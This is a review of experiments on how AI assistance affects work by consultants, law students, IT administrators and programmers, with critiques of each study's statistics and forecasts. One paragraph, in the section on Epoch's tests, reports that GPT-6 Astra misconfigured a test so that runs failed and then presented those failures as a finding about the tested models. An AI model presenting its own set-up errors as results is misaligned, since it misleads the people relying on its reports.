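Merali directly compares AI's effects on the two types of task, which is necessary to test whether the benefits depend on complexity. The estimated benefits are larger for analytical tasks on all four measures, but the evidence for a difference isn't strong on any of them. The effect on total earnings is $1.23 per minute larger for analytical tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about $0.04 to $2.42. The effect on grades is 0.55 points larger, but the interval runs from slightly below zero to more than a full point, so the experiment doesn't establish whether AI improved quality more on one type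 of task.

The last row is the most puzzling. Across all tasks, AI saved only 2.4 of the control group's 27 minutes (9%), which could easily be due to chance. Yet Merali reports that base earnings per minute rose by 81%.

Average earnings per minute can rise much more than average time falls, because very fast workers have a large effect on the earnings average. Suppose two people are each paid $15 for a task that takes one of them 10 minutes and the other 50, so they earn $1.50 and $0.30 per minute. If AI halves the first person's time and doesn't change the second's, average time falls by 8% while average earnings per minute rise by 83%. The gap between task types could therefore depend largely on people who pasted an analytical task into the chatbot and submitted the answer within a few minutes, which was harder to do when the facts were in a long report.

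The 81% is also too high for the average worker. It divides the gain of $0.56 by $0.69, the constant in a regression that adjusts for task and profession, so the baseline is unassisted work on one reference task. The control group's average was $0.98, which makes the gain 57%.

Measuring gains in dollars per minute also makes AI's benefit look larger on short tasks. If AI halves the time for a 20-minute task, base earnings rise from $0.75 to $1.50 per minute, a gain of $0.75. If it halves the time for a 40-minute task, the gain is half as large. The tool tasks probably took longer, which could explain some of the gap.

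Merali may not have planned the split between task types in advance. The public registration for what appears to be the same experiment lists time, earnings and grades as the main outcomes and includes a plan to compare workers by ability, but does not mention task types. The full analysis plan, which is private, might mention them. If the comparison was one of several that Merali tried, p-values of 0.043 and 0.050 are weak evidence.

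### A chatbot that could not open the report

Participants could only type text to the AI models and read text back. A consultant working on the Greek factory had to find the right passages before the chatbot could use them. In the simple time account, this adds to the time spent specifying the task, but a button for uploading files would remove most of that extra time. The managers who needed a Gantt chart had a similar problem, because the chatbot could describe a chart but couldn't fill in the spreadsheet.

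Merali acknowledges that the restriction may understate what AI can do, particularly on tool tasks. Other experiments suggest that the restriction matters a great deal. AI produced large gains on Cruces and colleagues' business problem and on the Central Bank of Ireland's questions about an insurance report, where people had assistants built to handle the documents.

The tool tasks were not clearly more complex, either. Under the four-question rubric, the Greek assignment gets a "yes" for context and perhaps another for knowledge. Its goal is clear, and one wrong figure does not make the others wrong. In one of the analytical tasks, by contrast, a consultant plans how an investment firm should adopt AI even though many of its senior advisers oppose it. This task requires expertise, has no single right answer and involves phases that build on one another, so it could get three "yes" answers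 and count as complex.

Merali describes the analytical tasks as well defined, but several of them had vaguer goals than the tasks that needed other software. If unclear goals explained where AI was less useful, AI should have helped less with the analytical tasks, not more.

Merali also reports that each year of model progress reduced the time taken by 10.7% on analytical tasks and 4.8% on tool tasks. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, abilities and familiarity with AI, the reductions are about 10.4% and 9.6%, so there is little evidence that model progress helps less with tool tasks.

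An experiment could test whether the interface or task complexity explains the smaller gains on multi-step tasks that need other software. It would give all workers the same multi-step tasks and randomly assign each worker a text chatbot or an agent that can open files and edit spreadsheets. If workers with the agent gained as much as workers do on analytical tasks, the interface was the problem. If they still gained much less, complexity would be a better explanation.

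### What agents can do alone

Agents that use other software are now common, and they handle much longer assignments than Merali's. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, agents use Google's office tools to attempt investment banking, corporate law and consulting tasks that take professionals several hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the best score, 75.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models also complete substantially more freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

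AI models perform much worse on projects that last weeks and have material scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks in one test of such projects. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

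Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do this sort of work.

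An earlier round in October covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that required judgement.

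In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The rubric covers this kind of interdependence, where a mistake in the set-up ruins the conclusion. By contrast, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

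These tests measure what AI produces alone, so they do not show how much it helps a person. Hong and colleagues point out that a draft that meets 65% of the criteria can be useful. However, somebody still has to check it and fix each mistake, and none of these tests measured how long that takes.

### Better models, similar grades

Merali also compared the quality of work by people alone, people with AI, and AI alone, on the analytical tasks only. People alone averaged 3.5 out of 7, and people with AI averaged about 4.3.

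When models worked alone, their average grade rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The weakest models scored around 3.3–3.7, and the strongest above 6. But people using the strongest models produced work that averaged about 4.3, the same as people using the weakest.

| Work on analytical tasks | With a weak model | With one of the strongest models |
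|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3.3–3.7 | 5.0–6.0 or higher |
| Person with AI | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |

Participants in Merali's experiment improved on the weak models' drafts, but would apparently have got better grades by submitting the strong models' answers unchanged. Noy and Zhang similarly found no difference between raw ChatGPT output and the work of people who used it, and BCG's consultants tended to get lower grades the further they departed from GPT-4's draft. Merali's finding is more striking because participants could double their pay by reaching a grade of 5, and the best models' unedited answers reached that grade on average.

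Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough, and that they bring strong drafts down towards their own level. The experiment doesn't show how this happened. Participants may have made good answers worse by rewriting them, but they may also have got weaker answers to begin with because they pasted in only part of the instructions or asked about one section at a time. A warning not to edit would address only the first problem.

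The flat trend in assisted quality is also uncertain. Each tenfold increase in compute changed assisted quality by an estimated −0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.27. Assisted quality could therefore have risen by about a quarter of a point per tenfold increase, though almost certainly more slowly than the quality of AI working alone.

A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found that a better model did help people on a long technical task. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave participants eight working hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

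One likely reason for the difference is that some work is easier to judge. Anyone can time a program and keep the faster version, but a consultant who edits a memo can't easily tell whether the new version deserves a 4 or a 6. If this explanation is right, better models will help people most where good work is easy to recognise, which may have little to do with how complex the task is. But the pilot had no group without AI, and a single task isn't enough to confirm the explanation.

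### From minutes to economic growth

Small differences in the benefit per task can lead to large differences in forecasts of economic growth. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimates that productivity will rise by at most 0.66% over ten years. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that economy-wide productivity rises by roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on each. Merali uses the same framework and estimates a rise of about 20%, or 1.8% a year.

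The calculation multiplies four numbers:

- the share of tasks exposed to AI, which both put at 19.9%
- labour's share of the cost of those tasks, which both put at 57%
- the average benefit on a task, which is 27% for Acemoglu and 175% for Merali
- the share of exposed tasks that firms would find profitable to hand to AI.

Multiplying Acemoglu's first three numbers gives 0.199 × 0.57 × 0.27 = 3.1%. The fourth must be a little over a fifth to give 0.66%. Merali assumes that AI will be cheap enough to make every exposed task profitable, so the fourth number is 1. This assumption alone makes the estimate four to five times as large. Merali's larger benefit per task multiplies it by another 6.5.

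To get the 175% figure, Merali first treats the 81% rise in base earnings per minute as the benefit of current models, then assumes that better models will keep reducing the time per task by 8% a year, as they did in the experiment. After five years, tasks would take 0.92⁵, or 66%, of the time they take with AI now, and output per minute would be 1.81 ÷ 0.66 = 2.75 times that of someone without AI. Merali uses this year-five figure, the midpoint of the decade, to represent all ten years.

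The result is very sensitive to how the benefit is measured. In the table below, the first and fourth rows are the published estimates and the others are recalculations:

| Assumptions | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.66% |
| Acemoglu's, but every exposed task is profitable | 3.1% |
| Merali's, with no further progress in AI | 9.2% |
| Merali's estimate | 19.9% |
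| Merali's, with the benefit as a cost saving | 7.2% |
| The same, starting from the average minutes saved | 4.5% |

The fifth row matters because Acemoglu's formula requires a cost saving, while 175% is a rise in output per minute. The two are close only when they are small. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per minute spends 64% less time on each task, and no saving can exceed 100%. The sixth row replaces the 81% with the 9% reduction in average time, which is closer to what an employer who pays by the hour would save. This row leaves out improvements in quality, so its estimate may be too low.

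The 8% annual trend is also doubtful. Merali estimated it by treating the control group as if it had a model from November 2022, so part of the trend is the benefit of having AI at all. The 81% already includes that benefit, so the calculation partly counts it twice. Among AI users alone, a tenfold increase in compute reduced task time by about 6%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.31).

Other choices may make Merali's estimate too low. The gain by the end of the decade should depend on the AI models in use then, and replacing year five with year ten in Merali's formula gives 36%. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of scientific research.

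Task complexity affects both forecasts, though less than some of these assumptions. Acemoglu's allowance for smaller gains on hard-to-learn tasks lowers his estimate from 0.66% to about 0.5%. In Merali's experiment, the gain in base earnings on tool tasks was about a third of the gain on all tasks. Reducing the 81% in the same proportion gives 26%, almost exactly the benefit Acemoglu assumed. If every exposed task in the economy were like the tool tasks, Merali's forecast would fall from 20% to about 10%. But a forecast for the next decade should not include this reduction, because the smaller gain on tool tasks came from chatbots' inability to open PDFs.

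## Legal and IT tasks where the more complex work gained most

Merali found smaller gains on tasks that involved long documents and other software, but the chatbots in that experiment could not open files. Trials of newer tools in law and IT administration, most of which could search the relevant documents or data themselves, have reported larger gains on more complex work. Estimates from everyday use of Anthropic's Claude models suggest the same pattern. The first trial of legal work, which used the original GPT-4, did not show this pattern.

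### Four legal documents with GPT-4

For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz initially enrolled 60 students at the University of Minnesota Law School. During the study, 22 participants dropped out and the researchers replaced them from a waiting list. In the end, 59 students completed the experiment. In the summer of 2023, each of them did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work:

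- Complaint: draft the document that starts a lawsuit, with the legal elements of each claim supplied.
- Contract: write an agreement of at most two pages between a homeowner and a house painter, with the main terms supplied.
- Handbook: find the relevant laws and write a page for an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk.
- Memo: read four court cases and advise a client whether a product needs an allergen warning.

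Half the students used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half used it for the handbook and the memo. All of them first watched about two hours of training videos. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4, and the students timed themselves.

| Task | Time without AI | Time saved with GPT-4 | Grade without AI (4.0 scale) | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
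| Contract | 70 min | 32% | 3.00 | +0.24 |
| Complaint | 161 min | 24% | 3.14 | +0.17 |
| Handbook | 37 min | 21% | 3.20 | +0.07 |
| Memo | 244 min | 12% | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The time saving averaged 22% across the tasks, but total hours fell by only 19% because the longest task had the smallest percentage saving. The improvement in grade was statistically significant only for the contract, where it was equal to about two-thirds of the difference between a B and a B+.

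The contract was short and came with its terms, and it gained most on both measures. The memo required students to apply several cases to a client's problem, and it gained least. The memo's complexity may not be why, because GPT-4 had a text limit that probably affected the memo more than the contract. It returned an error if a student pasted in more than two or three pages, so students had to enter long cases in pieces, and several complained that this slowed them down. Everyone also did the memo last, when they may have been tired.

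Another reason for caution is that the students took turns using GPT-4. The half who used it for the contract and the complaint were the control group for the handbook and the memo. If that half happened to be slightly faster or better writers, AI's benefit would look too large on the first two tasks and too small on the other two, which is the pattern in the table. The two halves had almost identical average grades from their first semester (3.35 and 3.34), but grades are a weak measure of speed.

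Even without this problem, the 0.31-point gap between the effects on the contract and memo grades is not very certain. If the two estimates are independent, the published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.16 for the gap, which makes it borderline statistically significant. But a chance difference between the halves would push the two estimates in opposite directions, so the true uncertainty is larger.

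### Six assignments with newer tools

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of AI with 127 students from the Minnesota and Michigan law schools in October and early November 2024. One was Vincent AI, a legal tool from vLex that uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches legal sources and gives the passages it finds to an AI model, which bases its answer on them. The other was OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering.

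Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the six assignments: an email to a client, a legal memo for a partner, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate (a request to combine cases), a letter about whether a non-compete agreement was enforceable, and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two assignments with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. The combinations rotated so that about a third of the students did each assignment under each condition.

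Graders scored accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, and the average of the five scores was the measure of overall quality. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the ranges from the working paper:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% |
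| Time saved, on five of the six | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations (made-up cases or facts) | 3 | 11 |

In the published article, Schwarcz and colleagues report that AI raised productivity by 50–130% on five of the six assignments. They single out the persuasive letter and the analysis of the complaint as complex tasks on which the tools did exceptionally well. (The working paper gave gains of 34–140%.)

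Choi and colleagues had found hardly any improvement in quality with GPT-4, so the newer tools were probably better, though the assignments also differed.

### Quality per minute

Schwarcz and colleagues calculated productivity by dividing overall quality by the minutes a student reported, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024). The published gains are larger than the changes in average quality and average time can explain. Combining the largest improvement in quality with the largest time saving gives a gain of 78% for o1-preview (1.28 ÷ 0.72 = 1.78) and 83% for Vincent AI (1.15 ÷ 0.63 = 1.83), both well below the published 130%.

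This is probably because the researchers calculated the ratio for each student and then averaged the ratios, which gives very fast students a large influence, as in Merali's experiment.

Quality per minute also rewards poor work done quickly. A student who earns the minimum score of 1 in five minutes gets 0.2 points per minute, while one who earns a perfect 7 in an hour gets 0.12.

This weakens the comparison between tasks. A student can finish a complaint analysis very quickly by giving the complaint to the AI tool and submitting its answer. If some students did this, the assignment would show an exceptional productivity gain whether or not it was complex. Ranking the assignments separately by time and by quality would better show where AI helped most.

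### Better presentation, mixed accuracy

Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, which make up three-fifths of the overall score. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three assignments, while Vincent AI did so on fewer. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when they analysed the complaint. According to LawNext, that assignment required students to analyse only a single document, which they already had.

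Hallucinations were rare but could be harmful. If all 127 students finished their assignments, they handed in 254 pieces of work with each tool. That would mean about one hallucination per 23 pieces with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that the rate with Vincent AI was about the same as for students working without AI.

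Lijo's method of weighing time saved against errors can be applied to these numbers. Suppose that o1-preview saved 30 minutes per assignment and caused eight extra hallucinations across 254 assignments. It would save time overall only if each extra hallucination took less than about 16 hours to fix on average. A supervising lawyer who checks the citations could find a made-up case in minutes, but if the case reached a judge, the consequences could take far longer to deal with.

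The results for Vincent AI are also relevant to whether complex tasks require skilful prompting, because the tool supplies ready-made prompts based on the task and the documents a student uploads. Students had to do more of the prompting themselves with o1-preview, yet their work improved more, so better prompts were not enough to make up for the other differences between the tools. Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o, an older kind of model than o1-preview, and students did not use either model both with and without ready-made prompts.

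Schwarcz and colleagues state that OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund the research. The two law schools and two law firms funded it.

### Complex but clearly structured?

Schwarcz and colleagues registered the trial on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after it had ended. In the registration, they did not define complexity or predict that complex assignments would gain more, and mentioned only that they might analyse groups of similar tasks. Describing the letter and the complaint analysis as complex is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a ranking made before anyone had seen the results.

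The main results compare students with and without AI on each assignment, so they do not directly test whether AI helped more on those two than on the others. Under the rotation, each group of students also worked without AI on two assignments, so a group that happened to be slow would make AI look better on both.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance most on the "most complex but clearly structured legal task". They report that results varied more on a more ambiguous assignment, and that some of the stronger students did worse with AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. This fits the researchers' view that ambiguity limits AI's usefulness more than complexity does.

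The two assignments that Schwarcz and colleagues single out, writing a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, partly support this reading. A persuasive letter has a definite purpose, and the complaint was a self-contained document. But analysing one complaint is not obviously more complex than writing a legal memo for a partner, which may require searching for relevant law.

Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement, although it is one of the most standardised documents that lawyers write. This result counts against the idea that AI's benefit depends on clear structure. In the trial by Choi and colleagues, by contrast, the contract was the only document whose grade improved significantly. Neither the type of document nor the clarity of its goal accounts for both results. The difference may be that students without AI could start from one of the many published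 templates for non-disclosure agreements, which would leave AI less to add.

### Seven checks on a debt case

A more recent trial distinguishes between the amount of material to search and the reasoning required, both of which make legal work demanding. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied cases in which a company that has bought a debt asks a court to rule in its favour because the debtor never responded. Before the court agrees, somebody has to check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, and research attorneys at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases spend about four minutes on each.

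The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes for each. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the evidence, with links to the original pages. Students with the assistant took 26% less time per requirement on average and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate.

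| Requirement | What the check mainly involves | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | Searching many pages | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | Searching many pages | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Balance owed | Searching many pages | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Sworn declaration | Searching many pages | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Request matches complaint | Comparing two documents | 90% | 91% | 24% |
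| Chain of ownership of the debt | Searching and further reasoning | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | Looking in one place | 95% | 98% | 7% |

The assistant saved the most time on the four requirements that involve searching many pages for specific facts. It saved less on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, and on the debtor's agreement, where there was little to search. Neither of those two savings was statistically significant. The benefit therefore seems to have increased with the amount of material but not with the need for further reasoning, although both would ordinarily make a task more complex.

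This explanation came after the results, and the differences between the savings on individual requirements could be partly due to chance. Accuracy improved most on the three requirements where unaided students made the most mistakes, for the simpler reason that these had the most room for improvement. The assistant reduced errors by a similar proportion, between 44% and 62%, on six of the seven requirements, although only three of those reductions were statistically significant.

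At the Central Bank of Ireland, AI lowered scores on a question whose answer was scattered through an insurance report. One difference is that more preparation went into the legal assistant. Worledge and colleagues broke each requirement into smaller questions, wrote separate search instructions for them and improved those instructions on 20 practice cases. In terms of the simple time account, they had already done the specifying, and the quoted evidence made checking quick. Students caught most of the wrong recommendations but still accepted some. Such preparation would be worthwhile for a court with thousands of similar cases, but not for a lawyer with a single unusual case.

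### Security Copilot

Microsoft's own researchers report the largest advantage for complex work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), Bono and Xu tested Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for people who manage an organisation's user accounts and devices. They recruited 182 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and excluded one who finished implausibly fast with a very low score. A random half could use Security Copilot inside two of Microsoft's administration programs, and the control group used the same programs without it.

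The participants answered 11 questions about an imaginary organisation. Bono and Xu defined complexity by answer format, reasoning that a list of options reduces mental effort. Multiple-choice questions, such as what a particular security setting does, were the simplest. Questions with several correct options came next, such as which of seven users had signed in on devices that complied with company policy. Free-response questions, such as summarising a user's sign-ins for a colleague, were the most complex.

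| | Multiple choice | Several correct options | Free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without Copilot | 45% | 68% | 22% |
| Score with Copilot | 50% | 83% | 55% |
| Relative improvement | 12% | 22% | 146% |
| Share of the missing marks gained | 10% | 46% | 42% |
| Estimated time | 25% longer | 24% shorter | 61% shorter |

People with Copilot reported 146% more relevant facts in their free responses. Much of the contrast with the other formats comes from the scoring. People can sometimes guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and on questions with several correct options, the researchers scored each option separately, so random guessing would earn about half the marks. A blank free response earns nothing, so the control group's free-response score was very low, which makes any improvement look large as a percentage.

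The gains were 5, 15 and 33 percentage points, so free responses still gained the most. But people who score 68% can improve by at most 32 points. As a share of the marks the control group missed, the gains from Copilot were about the same on the intermediate format (46%) as on the most complex one (42%). Only the multiple-choice questions differed on that measure.

The free-response scores may also favour AI-written text. An AI model marked the answers by counting how many items they included from a list of key facts, so a long answer could score well even if it also contained irrelevant or false statements. Bono and Xu had the model rate clarity and organisation separately, and Copilot roughly doubled those ratings too, but they don't measure accuracy.

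Four multiple-choice questions and one free-response question all concerned the effects of device policies. Copilot raised the multiple-choice score from 45% to 50%, which could easily be due to chance, and the free-response score from 18% to 69%. Because these questions covered similar subject matter, the larger gain on free-response questions is not only due to topics that suited Copilot. It could still be because writing down everything relevant is a different task from choosing one correct answer, and Copilot was built partly to summarise data.

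The same free-response question fits poorly with the idea that open-ended work gains less. It asked how a policy might affect users, which was more open than asking which policies had caused failed sign-ins, yet it gained 51 points, while the two free-response questions about sign-ins gained 24 on average. However, this is only one question, and the list of key facts gave it a clearer standard of success than most open-ended work has.

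### Sixty-one per cent less time than an estimate

Because people with Copilot scored higher, Bono and Xu based the time savings on an estimate of how long the control group would have needed to reach the same score, rather than on the control group's actual times. They fitted a straight line to the control group's scores and times, then used it to find the time at the Copilot group's average score.

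For free responses, this means extending the line from an average score of 22% to 55%, which gives an estimate of 44 minutes for the control group, compared with 17 minutes for people who had Copilot. The estimate assumes that people who scored 22% could have reached 55% simply by working longer. It also depends on how the researchers group the questions. The control group's estimated times for the three formats add up to 74 minutes, but the same method applied to all 11 questions together gives 63 minutes.

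The adjustment probably makes Copilot look worse on the multiple-choice questions. In the control group, people who knew an answer seem to have responded quickly, while others spent longer and still got it wrong. The fitted line therefore implies that the control group would have needed less time, not more, to score higher. Copilot was also slow to respond, and people spent extra time on the first multiple-choice question, perhaps because they were learning to use Copilot. Without that question, the time difference falls to 11% and is no longer statistically significant.

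Bono and Xu say the benefits increase with complexity, but they report no direct test of the differences between formats. The gap between free responses and multiple choice is probably too large to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear because complexity, answer format and scoring all changed together. Microsoft employees also designed the questions, the imaginary organisation and the scoring used to test a product that Microsoft sells.

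Copilot's benefit could have looked smaller in the trial because a quarter of the control group said they had used another AI tool, usually ChatGPT. It could also have looked larger than it would be in a real IT department, because more than a quarter of the participants had at most a year's experience in either field and all of them were working with an unfamiliar organisation's data. An administrator who already knows which policies cause trouble would have less to gain from a summary of them.

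## Software development, from single exercises to real projects

Researchers have tested AI assistance for programmers on tasks ranging from a simple exercise to maintaining large, old projects. Up to early 2025, the measured benefit shrank as the work became more realistic, from a 56% time saving to a 19% slowdown. This decline is consistent with AI helping less on complex work, but it could have other causes, because the developers, tools and outcome measures changed along with the tasks. Familiarity with the work may also matter, since in the trial that found a slowdown, AI slowed developers most on the tasks they knew best.

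### A toy web server

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. The other 50 worked without it but could search the internet. Faster work earned more, from $20 for taking over two and a half hours to $160 for finishing in half an hour or less.

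Participants had to write a very small web server in JavaScript. The server only had to read a request written as text and return the right reply, such as the contents of a file, or the error code 404 if the file did not exist. It did not have to handle real network traffic. Participants received some starting code, a short list of rules and 12 automatic tests, and were timed until their program passed all 12.

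Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, so the widely cited 55.8% is a very rough estimate.

The researchers had removed most of the extra time that using AI adds to a task. The rules specified the task almost completely, and developers could check a suggestion just by running the tests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one standardised exercise rather than collaboration on a large project, and that they did not examine code quality.

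### Ordinary work at three companies

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company later gave a random subset of their developers a similar tool to use in their normal jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combines the three experiments, which covered 4,867 developers. Those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

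The 26% increase in completed tasks is well under half the gain that Peng and colleagues found, whether measured as output per hour or time per task. Their 56% reduction in time amounts to 126% more output per hour. Developers who complete 26% more tasks in the same hours spend about 21% less time on each. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the increase as roughly half of Peng and colleagues' figure, but the 26% and 56% are on different scales.

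Part of the fall probably arises because developers at a large company also spend time in meetings, reading other people's code and waiting for approval. A tool that completes lines of code does little to help with any of that, however hard the programming is. The 26% is also an average over all the tasks developers worked on, so we cannot tell from it whether easy or hard tasks gained more. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers.

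*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a trial at Google that also used a single fixed task, but a harder one. With or without AI features, 96 engineers did a complex assignment of the kind found in a large firm. Those with AI were about 21% faster, again with a wide confidence interval. The estimate is well below Peng and colleagues' 56%, but the two trials tested different tools on very different people. Google's engineers may have had less to gain than the freelancers.

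### Veterans in their own projects

METR then tested AI on real development work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who help maintain well-known open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

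Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to rush.

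The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The forecast adjusts for differences in task length. β was about 0.17, so tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed (e^0.17 ≈ 1.19), with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Without the adjustment, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%, because the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly longer.

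The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked for forecasts were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively. In contrast, Peng and colleagues' participants underestimated their productivity gain, guessing only 35%.

Put on a common scale, the four trials form a neat sequence:

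| Trial | Work | Developers | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Toy web server | Freelancers | 56% less |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | One complex company task | Google engineers | about 21% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Whatever came up at work | Staff of three companies | about 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues | Real tasks in large, mature projects | Long-standing contributors | 19% more |

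Better AI models can't explain this pattern, because the tools improved between the first trial and the last while the benefit fell. But more than complexity changed between the trials. The people in the last row also knew their code far better than the freelancers could have known the exercise. The outcome measures differ too. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to a project. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise this count without more work getting done, for example if developers split their changes into smaller pieces.

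### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn that the evidence for each is only suggestive, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few tasks per group.

Excessive optimism is first in their list, and it must be part of the explanation. Developers who were allowed to use AI could also ignore it, so anyone who judged its usefulness correctly would never have lost time, but people kept using it because they thought it was helping.

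The AI models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before throwing the result away and starting again by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but not by enough to make up for the extra work.

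Two other explanations concern the projects. Developers reported that AI performed poorly on large and complicated code. One said that it introduced as many errors as it fixed during a big reorganisation. AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. Both explanations fit the view that complexity lowers the benefit, particularly the kind of complexity covered by the rubric's question about context. But they rest mainly on what developers said. The experiment included no small, new projects for comparison, so it could not measure how much size and age mattered.

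The last explanation is familiarity. Before the random assignment, Becker and colleagues had developers rate their experience with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they had done many times and on tasks they could complete from memory. It was often useful on unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used a particular feature of Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, thought that AI had saved three hours.

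In the trial, AI did relatively better on tasks that required more new knowledge from the developer and worse on tasks that were routine for that developer, which weakens the trial as evidence that AI fails on complex work. Lobentanzer attributes the gap between this trial's results and those of Peng and colleagues to complexity. Developers' familiarity with the work is a better-supported explanation, although both factors could easily have contributed.

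Lack of practice with AI is a less convincing explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. The only developer known at publication to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25% faster with it. But a second developer later reported over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks reduces the apparent gain to roughly zero.

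### Did longer or harder tasks fare worse?

Becker and colleagues could have tested whether the slowdown grew with task length, since every task came with a forecast of how long it would take without AI. They used the forecasts to make the main estimate more precise and to calculate how much time developers expected AI to save, but they did not estimate whether AI's effect differed between short and long tasks. To do so, they would need to add one term to their equation, the product of AI access and the forecast. Without that term, the equation assumes that AI changes the time by the same percentage on a 20-minute task as on a four-hour one.

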